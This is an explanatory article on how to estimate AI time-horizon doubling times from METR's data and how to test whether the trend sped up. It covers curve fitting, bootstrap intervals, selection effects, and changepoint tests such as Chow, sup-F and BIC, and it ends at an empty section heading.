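# Detecting changes in doubling time from short, noisy AI capability trend series

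## The time-horizon trend and the claim that it sped up

An AI model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the work it can do by how long that work takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since added newer models to its chart. The original chart showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 on, with a hint of faster growth from 2024, perhaps a doubling every four months. It is hard to tell whether the pace really changed, because the chart has only a dozen or so leading models and each one's horizon is uncertain.

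### What a time horizon is

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or two and the longest many hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts. One task, which took people 56 minutes, is to work out the rules for converting data files from one format to another from a few sample files, then write a short program that does the conversion.

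The researchers then gave the tasks to AI agents, meaning language models with software that lets them run commands on a computer and read the results. For each model, they fitted a curve relating the time a task takes a human to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. The file-conversion task is almost exactly that long, so judging by length alone, the model would have about even odds of completing it.

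The 59 minutes is how long the tasks take people. Agents usually work several times faster on the tasks they can complete. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of about that length, and an agent's success rate can vary widely between those tasks. On its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

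Requiring 80% success instead of 50% gives a much shorter horizon, around 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 80% horizon has doubled at almost the same pace as the 50% one (every 213 days against 212). This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both horizons are read from the same two-parameter curve, as one of the paper's main authors pointed out in a later note for METR.

### Why the chart has a logarithmic scale

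GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, has a horizon of a second or so. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has one of nearly five hours. On an ordinary axis every model before 2024 would lie flat along the bottom. METR instead uses a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step upward is a doubling: the distance from one minute to two is the same as the distance from one hour to two. Growth that doubles at regular intervals then forms a straight line,

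log₂(time horizon) = a + b × (release date),

where b is the slope in doublings per month and the doubling time is 1/b. A doubling time of seven months is a slope of 1/7, or 0.143 doublings a month. A doubling time of four months is a slope of 0.25. Over a year the first gives 1.7 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.3, and the second gives three doublings, which multiplies it by 8.

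The two lines separate slowly at first. Six months after a switch from the slower pace to the faster one, the horizon would be only about 1.6 times what the old line predicts, though after two years it would be almost six times. The uncertainty on any single model's horizon has historically been about a factor of two in each direction, according to the same METR author, so a change of pace can be well under way before anyone could detect it.

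### How the claim developed

Kwa and colleagues saw a hint of a speed-up before they estimated the seven-month doubling time. In exploratory work, they measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found that the time horizon doubled about every six months. When they kept only the 2024 models, it doubled about every three. They judged that result too unstable to extrapolate from, so they extended the series back to GPT-2 and GPT-3 by writing 66 tasks that take people a few seconds each, short enough to measure those models' abilities. With these tasks included, the horizon doubled every 212 days (about seven months) between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. A confidence interval is the range of values that are plausible given the data. METR computes it by randomly redrawing the tasks and attempts thousands of times, refitting the trend each time, and keeping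 the middle 95% of the estimates.

OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run line, and the researchers wrote in the abstract that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". In the body of the paper they called the gap "difficult to distinguish from noise", though it remained when they changed the method, for example by giving partial credit for incomplete work. As a check, they used only models from 2023 on and left out the very short tasks, and got a doubling time of 191 days, within 11% of the long-run rate.

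This check is weak evidence against a speed-up in 2024. A line that starts in 2023 averages over models from before and after the suspected change, so it would show only part of any acceleration. The models from 2023 on also appear in both fits, which pulls the two estimates together. A later version of the paper, which included one more strong model, gave doubling times of 172 days for the recent models and 207 days for the whole period. The recent slope was then about 20% steeper, and the paper now described it as possibly faster, though the difference was still within the margin of error.

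That additional model was o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Like o1, it is a reasoning model, trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. METR measured its horizon at 94 minutes. Less than two months earlier, the record was a little under an hour, held by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the seven-month pace, the record would have reached only about 66 minutes by o3's release. In August, after GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The METR paper had estimated 104 days from its 2024 models, which shows how imprecise an estimate from a single year can be.

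By the end of 2025 the longest measured time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The METR author estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, or one doubling every three and a half months. But in the same note the author still supported the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months, and warned against reading much into any one model's number.

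In January 2026, METR moved to a revised suite of 228 tasks that included more long ones (METR, 2026). The doubling time stayed at 196 days for the whole period but fell from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024. In the same announcement, METR described growth during 2025 as consistent with historical trends. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* instead interpreted the new numbers as growth of about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024.

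METR's suite then began to run out of tasks long enough to measure new models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In January, before joining METR, Cotra had guessed 24 hours for the end of the year. But the confidence interval on the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the number literally. The estimates were also becoming more sensitive to details of the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which alone lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

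The record no longer ends with Mythos Preview. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of roughly a human work week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These figures are second-hand and deserve less weight than METR's own tables. Both news accounts also misreport the original chart's doubling time as four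 months, which is the disputed figure, when the chart showed seven.

| Published | Models in the fit | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019–2025 | 212 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| March 2025 | 2023–2025, without the shortest tasks | 191 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| March 2025 | 2024 only | 104 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| August 2025 | 2025 only | about 135 days | Greenblatt |
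| January 2026, old suite | since 2019 / 2023 / 2024 | 196 / 165 / 109 days | METR |
| January 2026, revised suite | since 2019 / 2023 / 2024 | 196 / 131 / 89 days | METR |
| November 2026 | recent leading models | about 110 days | Faisal |

The "four months" cited in the debate is a rounded figure for the faster estimates in the table, which range from about three to four and a half months. Within each set of METR's measurements, fits that start later give shorter doubling times. Random scatter around a single straight line would not make this pattern more likely than the reverse. But fits that start later also cover fewer models and a shorter period, so the fastest estimates are among the least certain.

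### Four ways to explain it

If the trend did bend, a single straight line is the wrong way to summarize it. An analyst can instead use a piecewise fit, with two or more straight segments. A breakpoint is a date at which the slope or level changes. Two segments always fit the points at least as well as one because they have more freedom to follow noise, so a closer fit doesn't prove that the trend changed.

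A change in the doubling time can affect a long-range forecast much more than a proportional change in the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, and find that models would reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. A doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years, while a starting horizon half as long would add only 0.6 years.

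A rate change would have the largest consequences of the possible explanations. It would mean that the slope became steeper around 2024 and has stayed steeper, so later models should stay close to the faster trend line. Kwa and colleagues suggested that the rate might have changed because developers had begun to train models to carry out long sequences of actions, using reinforcement learning that rewards successful outcomes. They thought such training was more likely than not to raise the growth rate above its 2019–2024 level.

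They also allowed that the same training might give a one-time boost, in which developers make the easy gains first and growth then slows. The level would rise once and the old slope would resume, but a few models released during the rise would look just like a steeper trend. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a more drawn-out boost, with fast growth until reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, and a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Such a boost is especially hard to detect because, while it lasts, it is indistinguishable from a rate change.

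It is also possible that capability grew steadily and the apparent speed-up comes from an uneven time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Within that range, a small improvement in a model can raise its time horizon a lot. The leading models' horizons rose from about 5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 29 minutes with the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. This effect could well have produced the first hint of a speed-up, but it does less to explain the 2025 trend, because Fithian found the relation between task length and difficulty close to linear beyond 30 minutes.

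Longer tasks raise a different concern, because METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its revised suite and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too long or too short as a group, the recent slope is wrong too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) propagated the uncertainty in human times through to the trend and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, far too little to explain a drop from seven months to four. Without more data from METR, the analysis could not address the possibility that more able people worked on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time.

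Finally, the data are noisy. Models differ for many reasons, and with so few points, two or three strong releases in a row are enough to tilt the fitted line. People also began to ask about a change in 2024 after seeing that year's models, and choosing a starting date this way tends to exaggerate a change. Kwa and colleagues did not test for a change. They recommended that if growth kept exceeding the older slope, later work should use change-point analysis, a formal search for a breakpoint, to find out whether the difference is statistically significant.

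## How a doubling time is estimated and how uncertain it is

METR estimates a doubling time in two steps. It converts each model's passes and failures into a time horizon, then fits a straight line through the horizons of many models. Only the second step uses release dates. Fithian points out that nothing in the method for measuring a single model makes horizons rise over time, so the exponential growth on the chart is a finding, not an assumption. A change in the pace of that growth is harder to establish, because both steps add errors, and some of those errors can make a straight trend look bent.

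### From task results to a time horizon

For the later version of METR's paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had each model attempt each task about eight times and recorded every attempt as a pass or a fail. Where a task gave a graded score, they set a pass mark based on what people achieved. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. A model's chance of success, p, then falls as tasks get longer, along an S-shaped logistic curve:

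p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (ln h − ln t)))

Each model has its own h and β. For a task of length h the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β measures how sharply success drops off around that point. The same formula is easier to use when it gives the odds of success:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons, 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%, correspond to a β of about 1. The odds of success are then the 50% horizon h divided by the task length t, which gives about one to two (a one-in-three chance) on a two-hour task and about four to one (80%) on a 15-minute task.

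METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and a model that can do one can often do the others, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Because the curve has only two parameters, results on very easy tasks can affect the estimate for hard ones. In a March 2026 note for METR, Barry took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every attempt at a task under 15 minutes to a pass. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

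Barry also tried 11 other ways to fit the curve. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave horizon estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and most were shorter than the estimate from METR's method. Estimates for older models changed less. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used a single β for all models, and Fithian later confirmed that it beats METR's method on 11 of 12 accuracy measures.

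The forum post *How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic objection that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. It reproduces the trend using only each model's overall score and a fixed β. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that a quite different curve also gives exponential growth. The employee attributed the trend to tasks being spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of length and models' overall scores improving at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve and got a similar trend with wider error bars. So the choice of curve can matter a lot for the newest model, but the long-run slope does not depend on it.

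### How far off a single horizon can be

On the revised suite, METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. The top of that range is 2.1 doublings above the bottom, or about nine months of progress at the rate METR estimated for models since 2023. (METR's January 2026 figures for the revised suite, including this one, predate its March correction. The Opus 4.6 figures in this section come from after it.)

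The interval is so wide because a model's horizon depends mostly on the tasks of about that length, and METR has few long ones. During 2025 the leading models' horizons rose from about one hour to more than four, but according to *How to game the METR plot*, the first suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in roughly 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours. Those six came mostly from cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training its models in hacking, and that caution would have lowered Claude's point on the general trend.

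The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. This brought the top of Opus 4.5's interval down from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but a handful of tasks can still change a result. When Barry left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to a little over 7. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks that Opus 4.5 had passed at most half the time and Opus 4.6 passed nearly always. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

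The task lengths are uncertain as well. Barry estimated that 80% of human attempts take between a third of a task's true length and three times that length. When METR has no successful human attempt to use, as with most of the longest tasks, a researcher estimates the length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task the contributor wrote for HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks. METR's data listed the easy version of this task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 hours. Nobody had completed the task under timed conditions, and both the contributor and the person hired to test it earned more if the tester reported more hours.

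The testing software also makes some difference. When METR revised its task suite, it also switched from Vivaria, its own program for running the agents, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. To check the effect, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both programs. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Opus 4.5's changed little, from 289 to 270. Based on GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 alone, the switch would make growth look about 10% faster. But all the differences were well within the error bars, and when METR ran three models on the new tasks in both programs, each model's two horizons were almost the same.

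### From horizons to a doubling time

The second step uses ordinary least squares. Let x be a model's release date in months and y its horizon in doublings (log base 2). The line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible has the slope

b = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are averages over the models, and the doubling time is again 1/b. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in b, is

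SE(b) = s / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² )

Here s is the typical distance of a point from the line, in doublings. It covers both measurement error and real differences between models released at about the same time. If n models come out at regular intervals over L months, the standard error is roughly

SE(b) ≈ (s / L) × √(12 / n)

Doubling the time span halves the standard error of the slope, while doubling the number of models reduces it by only 30%. If 11 models (the number of record-setting models in METR's revised data) are spread over the 32 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, and s is half a doubling, the standard error is 0.016 doublings a month, or 7% of the slope for a doubling time of 131 days. If the same 11 models covered only 16 months, the standard error would be 14% of the slope, and reducing it to 7% over that span would take 44 models.

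*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* redid the analysis with only the 32 of 170 tasks that METR had kept fully private. In a reply, one of the METR paper's authors estimated that using so few tasks would make the error bars √(170/32) = 2.3 times wider. All 32 tasks were also too hard for any model before GPT-4, so the models in the fit covered two years instead of six, which tripled the error in the slope. Together, the two effects make the error 6.9 times larger. METR had the same problem early in the project, when its first chart used models released within six months of each other. Extrapolating that chart by a year gave a 95% interval from 30 minutes to two years.

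This is why the researchers measured GPT-2 and GPT-3. Over such a long span, the early measurements don't have to be precise. In a January 2026 note for METR (2026), one of the paper's authors wrote that the slope is about the same whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. But the early models help only with the long-run slope, and the pace since 2024 has to be estimated from models released since then.

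It is easy to get a doubling time by hand from three horizons that METR published for the revised suite:

| Model | Released | Horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Months since previous model | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 (32–106) | 23.4 | 4.1 | 5.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 (170–729) | 9.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 months |

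Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew from 3.5 to 60 minutes, a factor of 17.1, or log₂(17.1) = 4.1 doublings in 23.4 months. It then grew by a factor of 5.3 in nine months. The doubling time therefore seems to have fallen by about a third, from 5.7 months to 3.7. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet ends the first period and starts the second, so an error in its horizon changes the two doubling times in opposite directions. If its true horizon were 90 minutes, which is well inside the interval, the doubling time would be 5.0 months in the first period and 4.9 in the second, which is almost no speed-up.

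### Errors that shift the line and errors that bend it

That example changes only one model's horizon, but in practice much of the error affects all the models together. Kwa and colleagues explain that tasks taking people the same time can differ widely in difficulty for AI. If METR happened to pick ones that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long. Suppose every y is too high by the same amount c. Then the average ȳ is also too high by c, so c cancels out of yᵢ − ȳ and the slope b stays the same. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

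A choice of convention can also change all the horizons but hardly affect the doubling time. For example, METR combines several people's times on a task with the geometric mean. The January note for METR estimates that the arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher, so using it would lengthen all the horizons by roughly a quarter.

The errors are only partly shared, however. Kwa and colleagues measured how much better or worse each model did on each task than the task's length would predict, and found an average correlation of 0.38 between pairs of models. Models therefore tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, but with many exceptions. Horizon estimates for models far apart in ability also depend on different tasks. GPT-4's depends mainly on tasks that take minutes, and Opus 4.5's on tasks that take hours. If the long tasks in the suite are unusually easy for their length,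 only the recent models' horizons are overestimated, and the trend line becomes steeper at the end.

METR's own fitting mistake caused an error that varied with capability. Until 3 March 2026, the fit penalised large values of β (a common technique called regularisation) too strongly, which made every curve a little too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a curve that is too flat reaches 50% at too long a task length, and the opposite happens for a weak model. According to Barry, the penalty tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, which made growth look faster than it was. The effect on the trend was small. Even a 20% error in Opus 4.5's horizon is a third of a doubling, out of six and a half since GPT-4, and would change the average doubling time over that period by about 5%.

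Stretching the scale evenly makes growth look faster at every date, so it cannot produce a bend. To produce a bend, the error has to start at some level of capability, and noise in the task lengths could cause this. The longest lengths in a noisy list tend to be overestimates, because many of them are at the top only because they were overestimated. A model that can do these tasks then gets too much credit, while a weaker model that fails them is hardly affected.

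Barry tried to measure this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, seeing how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40% under METR's standard curve, while models before Opus 4.5 changed little. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A simpler check, which counted tasks longer than eight hours as eight hours long, shortened recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

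An error of this size matters much more for a recent change than for the long-run trend. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were 30% shorter than measured, the error would be half a doubling. That is small compared with the about 13 doublings since GPT-2. But the horizon doubled only 2.4 times between February and November 2025, so correcting the error would raise the doubling time for those nine months from 3.7 months to 4.7.

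One test is to leave out the tasks without human timings. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* did this with the original data, and almost nothing changed. But the best models at the time had horizons of about an hour, and it suggests that most of the excluded tasks were probably ones no model could do yet, so errors in their lengths didn't affect the curves. It cautions that this might not hold for the next year's models.

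### What the confidence interval covers

METR computes its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which redraws the tasks and attempts at random. The analysis program first draws whole task families with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same with the tasks in each chosen family, and then with the attempts at each chosen task. For the later version of the paper, Kwa and colleagues made 10,000 datasets this way and got an interval of 166 to 240 days around an estimated doubling time of 207 days.

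Drawing whole task families first makes the interval wider, so it reflects the uncertainty better. A model tends to pass or fail similar tasks together, so ten tasks from one family provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Drawing single tasks from the whole suite would treat them all as independent.

All 10,000 datasets contain the same models and the same human time for each task. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not from which models happened to be released. This is a serious gap when judging a claimed change of pace. If two companies happened to release unusually strong models in the same few months, those models would still be strong on a different set of tasks, so the interval would not account for the coincidence.

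By contrast, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, resamples the models 10,000 times and keeps the tasks fixed. Its bands therefore reflect variation between models but not the uncertainty in METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues also tried resampling the models as one of several separate checks on their forecast. They had little confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 alone because it included only seven leading models.

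The forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates everything in one step with a Bayesian model of the revised-suite data, and gets a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's two-step estimate for models since 2023 is also 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.5 to 5.3. The agreement suggests that METR's result is not an artefact of working in two steps. Both intervals come from fitting a single straight line, so neither is evidence about whether the pace changed.

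### The choice of starting date

On the revised suite, METR's doubling time falls from 196 days for the whole period to 131 days (107 to 161) for models since 2023 and 89 days (no interval given) for models since 2024. The whole-period estimate mixes results from the old and revised suites, because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and used their old horizons instead.

The three estimates are not independent, because each later period lies entirely inside the earlier ones. Leaving out the only two models from 2023, the March and November versions of GPT-4, shortens the doubling time from 131 to 89 days, or by about a third. Their horizons were 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, so a fit that starts in 2023 begins with eight months of almost no growth.

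The flat stretch could be real, since OpenAI may not have made GPT-4 much better at these tasks that year. It could also be noise, since the interval for each version spans a factor of more than four, and on the old suite the November version did clearly better than the March one. The earliest estimates of a faster pace were based on even less evidence. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the original suggestion of a doubling every three to five months relied on six data points.

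Moving the dividing line within the recent data can matter just as much. In the three-model example, the second period began with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. OpenAI released o3 less than two months later, and its horizon on the revised suite was 121 minutes. With o3 as the middle model, the doubling time is 4.9 months from GPT-4 to o3 and 5.2 months from o3 to Opus 4.5. The speed-up becomes a slight slowdown, even though the first and last points are unchanged. A least-squares line through all the models is less fragile than a calculation from three, but an analyst comparing two periods still has to decide where to divide the series.

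### Fitting only record-setting models

Most versions of the trend line leave out any model that did not beat all earlier ones. This is reasonable if the aim is to follow the best available AI. Companies also release small, cheap models, and including them would make the slope depend on how many of these METR chose to test. But the rule reduces the amount of data. METR had horizons for 33 models on the old suite, and 17 of them were record-setters.

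The rule also favours lucky measurements. When several models are about equally good, the one with the luckiest result is most likely to set the record, and those with unlucky results drop out of the fit. This bias grows with the number of similar models. If three equally capable models each have an independent error of 0.4 doublings, the highest of the three will on average be about a third of a doubling too high, while a single model would have no such bias. METR's data has only three models from before 2023 and many from 2024 and 2025, so the selection probably raises recent points more than early ones. That would make a steady trend look slightly faster at the end, but a third of a doubling could not by itself account for a fall in doubling time from seven months to four.

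The estimated doubling time also depends on which models METR chooses to test. METR warns on its results page that the list should not be treated as a complete record of the most capable models, because a single evaluation takes at least one or two weeks and its capacity is limited. In 2026 the page named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measured time horizon. If one of these would have set a record, the chart will not show that level of ability until METR tests a later model that reaches it, and progress will look slower in the meantime.

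Excluding the highest measurements makes a speed-up harder to detect. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's fitting rule and leaves out models with measured horizons above 16 hours, where the suite is unreliable. A model whose true horizon is close to 16 hours therefore stays in the fit if its measurement comes out low but is dropped if it comes out high. As a result, the remaining points near the limit are too low on average, which flattens the most recent part of the fitted line.

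## Searching for the date at which the trend changed

METR's doubling times for models since 2023 and since 2024 both depend on a chosen starting date. A changepoint search instead tries every possible date and keeps the one at which two trend segments fit the data best. The analyst no longer has to choose the date, but trying many dates makes it more likely that random scatter will look like a change of pace at one of them. A break found by searching therefore has to pass a stricter test than a break at a date fixed in advance.

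### Fitting two segments instead of one

The analyst first fits one straight line to all the models and adds up the squared vertical distances between the points and the line to get the sum of squared errors (SSE). The analyst then takes a possible break date, fits one segment to the models before it and another to the models after it, and computes the SSE again. After doing this for every admissible date, the analyst keeps the date with the lowest SSE and decides whether the SSE fell by more than chance would explain.

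If the two segments meet at the break, the trend is a hinge:

y = a + b₁x + b₂ × max(0, x − τ)

Here x is again the release date in months and y the horizon in doublings, and τ is the break date. The last term is zero before τ, so the slope is b₁ before the break and b₁ + b₂ after it. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four, b₁ would be 0.143 and b₂ would be 0.107. Another version also allows the level to jump by c doublings at the break:

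y = a + b₁x + [c + b₂(x − τ)] × (1 if x ≥ τ, otherwise 0)

Letting both the level and the slope change at the break date is the same as fitting two unconnected lines. A hinge model, in which the two lines meet at that date, has one parameter fewer, which matters in a short series, but it can fit a sudden jump only with a steeper slope.

The search has to leave out dates near either end, where one segment would have too few points. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) fits a hinge to temperatures since 1970, requires at least 60 monthly observations on each side, and finds a break close to 2014. METR had measured only 33 models on its old suite, so a search for a break in AI progress has to allow much shorter segments. If the two lines don't have to meet at the break, each side needs at least three models, because a line can fit any two points exactly.

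Even with that minimum, a search of the 11 record-setting models on METR's revised suite could not place a break at the start of 2024, because only two of them are from 2023. To allow that break, the series would have to include the old-suite horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

### Testing a date fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date in 1960, in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*. Hansen (1992) traces the underlying method back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1922, and credits Chow with apparently being the first to use it to test stability over time. For a straight-line trend, the test statistic is

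F = [(SSE₁ − SSE₂) / 2] / [SSE₂ / (n − 4)]

where SSE₁ is the error around one line, SSE₂ the error around two unconnected lines, and n the number of models. The 2 is the number of extra parameters (a second intercept and a second slope), and the 4 is the total number for two lines. F compares the improvement per extra parameter with the scatter that remains. If the trend never changed, F should be somewhere near 1. With 12 models and independent, normally distributed errors, it would exceed 4.46 only 5% of the time.

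The 5% significance level holds only if the analyst chose the break date without looking at the data. Hansen gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists "know" that the shock changed output growth because growth slowed afterwards, so they cannot use the same growth figures to test whether 1974 was a turning point. The same problem applies to 2024 in METR's data, so an F of 4.5 for a break in January 2024 would be weaker evidence than the 5% level suggests.

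### Correcting for the search

In 1960 the economist Richard Quandt suggested calculating the test statistic at every date and using the largest value. According to Hansen, few people did so for the next 30 years because nobody had worked out how large the maximum tends to be when there is no break. Donald Andrews published that result in 1993. The test is called sup-F because it uses the supremum, or largest value, of F over all the dates searched.

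Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives a corrected table of thresholds based on 100,000 simulations. When two parameters can change, as with a straight line, the 5% threshold for F in a very large sample is about 3.0 for a fixed date in the middle of the series. It rises to 5.9 if the analyst searches the middle 70% of the series, as is usually recommended, and is still 4.6 if the search covers only the middle fifth. An analyst who says only that the break was "some time around 2024" therefore still needs a much higher threshold than one who fixed the date in advance.

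A rule that doesn't correct for searching over many possible dates can give many false alarms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, searched for the best-fitting break and reported an acceleration if the later slope was at least twice the earlier one. In simulated data with no acceleration, this rule gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

Andrews's table is only a rough guide for capability trends. The theory behind it assumes that the explanatory variables fluctuate around a stable level, but release dates only increase. It also assumes a large sample, and Hansen's lecture slides *Structural Breaks* (2012) show how much sample size can matter even with about 200 observations. Hansen searched for a break in a forecasting equation for US economic growth from 1960 to 2011. The table gave a p-value of 0.008, meaning that a result this strong would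 occur less than 1% of the time if there were no break. Simulating the test on data like the actual data gave 0.106.

*Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) recommends always using simulation to set the threshold, even where a table exists. The analyst fits a single line, randomly flips the signs of the residuals (the distances of the points from the line), and adds them back to the line. This gives an artificial series with realistic scatter but no break. The analyst then runs the entire search on the artificial series and records the largest F. After 400 or 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F exceeds that of the real series. This p-value accounts for the search because each repetition includes it.

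A slope that steepens gradually can also produce a large sup-F, so a significant result doesn't show that the trend changed abruptly. It also doesn't show that the trend changed only once. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) extended the theory to several breaks. Analysts usually test no breaks against one or more, then one against two, and so on, typically up to five. Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% level for each of the five tests, which keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5%.

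A dozen models are too few to estimate five breaks, or even two with any confidence. But two changes are plausible, for example if reinforcement learning brought a period of fast growth that then ended. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, warn that tests for a single break can lose much of their power when there are two. In many regressions, a search for one break would still converge on one of the two true dates as the data accumulated. Casini and Perron cite a result that this fails for breaks in a linear trend, so the best-fitting single break in METR's series could fall on a date when the trend did not change.

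### BIC and short series

Analysts of METR's data have more often used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = n ln(SSE / n) + k ln(n)

The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second adds a penalty for each of the k parameters. The analyst calculates BIC for one line and for the best pair of segments, and chooses whichever has the lower value. The break date should count as a parameter because the analyst chose it to improve the fit, so two unconnected lines have three more parameters than one line.

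With 12 models, the penalty for three extra parameters is 3 × ln(12) = 7.5, so the two lines must reduce the SSE by at least 46% to offset it. Noise alone reduces the SSE by a fifth on average, even at a single date chosen in advance. A 46% reduction corresponds to an F of 3.4, below the 4.46 that an ordinary Chow test requires and well below Andrews's 5.9. Without a break, noise would produce a reduction that large about 8% of the time at one fixed date, and more often in a search. If the analyst forgets to count the break date as a parameter, the required reduction falls to 34%.

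BIC's penalty grows with the logarithm of n, so it protects against false breaks much better in long series than in short ones, and it is not a strict test at this sample size. Casini and Perron report simulations in which sequential tests estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did, and they mention newer criteria designed for break problems.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also uses BIC to choose between a straight line and a line with one break. But it then compares the result with other curves by how well each predicts later models.

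### A public search of METR's data

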